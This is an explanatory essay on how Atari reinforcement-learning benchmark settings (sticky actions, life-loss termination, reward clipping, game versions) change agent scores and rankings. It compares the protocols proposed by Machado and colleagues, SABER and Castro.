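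Stable-Baselines3's documentation warns that its version of the preprocessing can cause confusion during testing. If a player scores 400 points in a five-life game of Breakout, a program that counts each lost life as the end of an episode will report an average of 80. If reward clipping is still on, the program will average clipped rewards instead of game points.

Whether sticky actions are on depends on which version of a game the user opens. The ALE has had them on by default since version 0.5.0, according to the Arcade Learning Environment's *Environment Specifications*. But games also come in registered versions with their own settings. The maintainers cut the number of these from 960 to 210, according to the Arcade Learning Environment's *Environments* page. They kept a "v5" version of each game, with sticky actions at 25%, which was meant to follow the advice of Machado and colleagues.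 They also kept a "NoFrameskip-v4" version, which has no sticky actions, because it was the most popular.

The Baselines code accepts any game version with "NoFrameskip" in its name. Those versions once included both a "v0" series with sticky actions and a "v4" series without them, so two people running the same code could get different game behavior if their version names differed by one digit.

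| Starting point | Lost life ends the episode | Rewards clipped | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE "v5" game without a wrapper | No | No | 25% |
| ALE vector environment | No | Yes | Off |
| Gymnasium wrapper | No | No | Depends on the game version |
| Stable-Baselines3 wrapper | Yes | Yes | Off |
| Baselines wrappers | Yes | Yes | Depends on the game version |

The first two rows come from the same software package. Its maintainers advise users to check the sticky-action setting before comparing training curves. They also write that anyone who relays the life-loss signal without restarting the game "MUST" report it because it affects training so much.

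### What a mixed comparison measures

Suppose a researcher tests a new algorithm B under new settings and compares it with the published score of an older algorithm A, which came from old settings. The difference has two parts:

score(B, new) − score(A, old) = [score(B, new) − score(A, new)] + [score(A, new) − score(A, old)]

The first bracket is the improvement the researcher wants to know about. The second has nothing to do with B.

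Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the rules of Machado and colleagues, with sticky actions, no information about lives and all 18 joystick actions. They kept the 30-minute episode limit from Rainbow's original evaluation. On a scale where 100% is the human world record, the results were much lower than the published ones.

| Rainbow's settings | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
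|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
| Rules of Machado and colleagues | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |

The median fell by 1.59 percentage points, or more than a third. Toromanoff and colleagues compare this with the gap between DQN and Rainbow, which is 1.8 points when both train under the same rules. So the change of rules mattered nearly as much as all the improvements that separate the two algorithms. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because the 1.8 points come from scores with a 5-minute limit.)

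A mixed comparison would have been misleading for their own new agent, Rainbow-IQN. Its median was 2.81% after 30 minutes under the stricter rules. Compared with Rainbow's published 4.20%, the new agent would look 1.39 points worse, although it was 0.20 points better when both were tested under the same rules. That lead is small, about as large as the variation the team found between repeated runs on a subset of 14 games.

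The experiment can't show which rule lowered Rainbow's score, because three changed together. The scores were also reported differently. The original paper gave the score of the best policy found, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged 100 consecutive training episodes. They also used their own version of Rainbow, adapted from another programmer's code, which prioritized new experience slightly differently. They had tested the code they started from on some games under the original conditions and got consistent results, so a serious programming error is less likely. Most games had only one training run, but a drop of 1.59 points is too large to be explained by chance if the variation between runs is about 0.2.

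Measuring the three rules' effects separately would take a lot of computation. With each rule either on or off, there are eight combinations. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a year on one graphics processor (GPU) to train one agent once on all 61 games, so the full experiment would take eight GPU-years, or 40 with five runs per combination. Changing one rule at a time would take less computation but could miss interactions between two rules. For example, if a game waits for a particular button after each lost life, an agent choosing among 18 actions will probably take longer to find it than one choosing among four.

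### A different winner in Seaquest

Changing the settings can affect some algorithms' scores more than others, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Castro and colleagues found an example when they ran four agents on Space Invaders and Seaquest, using both the settings from each agent's own paper and Dopamine's common defaults, and averaged five runs of each.

In Space Invaders, the agents' relative performance was similar under the published and default settings. In Seaquest, C51 was far ahead under the published settings, and Rainbow led IQN by a smaller margin. Under the defaults, IQN led from early in training. A paper that tested only on Seaquest could have named either C51 or IQN as the best algorithm, depending on the settings.

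Seven settings could differ between the two sets of runs.

| Setting | DQN | C51 and IQN | Rainbow | Dopamine default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | Off | Off | Off | On |
| End of a training episode | Lost life | Lost life | Lost life | Game over |
| Random moves in training | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Random moves in evaluation | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Frames until random moves reach that level | 4 million | 4 million | 1 million | 1 million |
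| Frames before learning starts | 200,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Frames between updates of the target network | 40,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |

All seven settings changed for DQN, five for C51 and IQN, and two for Rainbow. IQN may therefore have overtaken Rainbow partly because it stopped exploring and began learning sooner, changes unrelated to sticky actions or lost lives. The reversal between C51 and IQN is more informative because their settings matched each other both before and after the change, so the two must have responded differently to the same change. It is not known which of the five settings caused the reversal.

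Castro and colleagues also tested sticky actions in isolation by running DQN and Rainbow with and without them. Scores usually fell with sticky actions, although Rainbow's rose in Space Invaders, and Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN. This suggests that sticky actions alone don't always change how agents rank, but the test didn't include IQN, so we can't use it to explain what happened in Seaquest.

They attribute the lower scores under Dopamine's defaults mostly to sticky actions. Machado and colleagues, however, found that sticky actions barely affected DQN in Seaquest, where its average score after 50 million frames was 1,397 without them and 1,431 with them. Both may be right, because a stronger agent that has trained for longer may depend more on exact timing and so lose more points when an action arrives a frame late.

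Even the "published" settings only approximate those in the papers. Dopamine's table lists DQN as making 1% of its moves at random during evaluation, but the 2015 paper used 5%. Dopamine's Rainbow also includes only three of the original's six improvements. The two sets of runs can still be compared with each other because they used the same code, but neither shows exactly how the original agents performed.

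### Common rules or full disclosure

Machado and colleagues responded to the confusion by proposing a standard protocol. A year later, Toromanoff and colleagues extended it into SABER, the Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Setting | Machado and colleagues (2018) | SABER (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| End of an episode | Game over only | Game over only |
| Sticky actions | 25% | 25% |
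| Actions | All 18 | All 18 |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 100 hours, or 5 minutes without a reward |
| Score | Average of the last 100 training episodes | Average of 100 consecutive training episodes |
| When to report it | 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames | The same |
| Human comparison | None required | World records |
| Reward clipping | Not specified | Not specified |

Using all 18 actions also avoids the problem that a game's reduced action set can differ between versions of the ALE. Toromanoff and colleagues mention a case where this difference prevented someone from reproducing a result in Breakout.

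Machado and colleagues also want researchers to tune their settings on one group of games and report results on another, as Bellemare and colleagues did in 2013. Otherwise, an algorithm may do well because its designers adjusted it to the test games.

SABER also requires training and testing conditions to match. The first version of Go-Explore reached record scores in Montezuma's Revenge by training without randomness, and the paper argued for benchmarks both with and without randomness in training. Toromanoff and colleagues required sticky actions in both training and testing, arguing that a realistic task doesn't become predictable during practice. Their rule suits a test of general learning, but someone training a robot in a simulator might reasonably want the option of exact repetition.

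Both protocols forbid life-loss termination but don't restrict reward clipping, although both conventions can change which policy is best. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep game-specific knowledge from the agent, because a wrapper can take the sign of a reward in any game with a score, but only some games have lives. It makes less sense if the aim is to have every agent pursue the same objective. Two agents can both follow SABER while one learns from the actual points and the other from their signs.

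Castro's 2025 recommendations ask researchers to report how each part of the experiment, including the discount factors, corresponds to the formal problem, rather than prescribing settings. Castro also suggests publishing the code, the versions of all libraries and a complete list of settings. The library versions matter more than they may seem to, because so much depends on the last digit of a game's name.

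Castro also argues that papers should justify the length of training, because it can affect which algorithm performs best. Recent experiments have ranged from 400,000 to 200 million frames.

The choice of games can have the same effect. When Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on subsets of games that researchers have used, the ranking sometimes changed dramatically. Castro therefore wants researchers to tune and test on separate games, and to focus more on individual games than on averages. The blogger yobibyte had run into the same problem with Double DQN, whose mean score was about 37% better than DQN's with Video Pinball included but only 19% better without it.

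The last recommendation is to choose benchmarks that researchers understand well, that vary widely, that can grow, and whose tasks the experimenters didn't design themselves. On that basis Castro defends continued use of the ALE, even though many researchers consider it nearly solved.

Disclosing settings is easier than agreeing on a common protocol, since nobody has to give up a preferred setting. It also keeps differences visible, whereas a common protocol might hide the fact that an algorithm works only under that protocol. But disclosure doesn't make scores from different settings comparable. If one agent trained with life-loss termination and another without it, readers know the comparison is unsound but not which agent is better. The Seaquest result rules out a standard correction, so somebody has to run both agents under the same settings to find out.

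### Partial adoption

Both kinds of advice have had some effect. Sticky actions and game-over endings became the defaults in Dopamine, and Gymnasium's wrapper cites Machado and colleagues as its guide. But Dopamine's experiments used the reduced action set because its interface to the games supplied that set. The "v5" games also use the reduced set, and the ALE's default time limit is 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes, whereas Machado and colleagues used five minutes.

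Papers from 2026 follow some of the advice. Zhang and colleagues score their agents on the final part of training, much as Machado and colleagues recommend, and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* states its effective frame skip, as Castro would want. But some agents still use reward clipping, and papers still differ in frame skip, time limit and even how they define an episode. Some of this variation is harmless, since *AtariBench*, a benchmark for vision-language models, doesn't need to use the same settings as a test of DQN.

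Life-loss termination is probably the least settled of the conventions. The libraries differ on it, so "standard Atari preprocessing" in a paper, with no further detail, could refer to either setting.

### The case for keeping the old settings

Researchers who keep DQN's settings have a reasonable argument. A score is useful mainly in comparison with other scores, and most of the famous ones come from agents trained with life-loss termination and without sticky actions. Anyone who adopts new settings loses those comparisons or has to retrain the old agents.

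Retraining is slow. On one GPU of the time, Castro and colleagues measured about 800 frames a second for DQN in Pong and 371 for IQN in Asterix. At those speeds, 200 million frames take about three to six days. For each agent in a comparison, five runs on each of 60 games would occupy a single GPU for 2.4 to 5.1 years. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that the time retraining takes is one reason researchers compare results from different protocols. They kept the old training length of 200 million frames themselves for continuity.

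The argument would be stronger if the older papers had all used the same protocol, but papers from 2013 to 2017 differed in their starting positions, random moves, choice of games and sometimes rewards. A new agent that uses life-loss termination and no sticky actions shares those two settings with some of the published results, but may still differ from them in the others.

Sharing results also saves much of the computation. Castro and colleagues ran their four agents five times on all 60 games, for 1,200 training runs, and published the logs and trained networks. A researcher who uses Dopamine's defaults can compare a new agent with those four without retraining them. Machado and colleagues published their full learning curves for the same reason. They report scores at several points in training, so a group with little computing power can stop at 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual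 number, and still have published scores for comparison.

Researchers can also maintain continuity with older results by using both protocols. Dopamine comes with configuration files for both the published settings and the common defaults, so a researcher can train the new agent once under each and compare each result with older scores from similar conditions. This doubles the compute needed to test the new agent, but still takes less than retraining several old ones. It would also show whether the new agent's advantage holds under both protocols.
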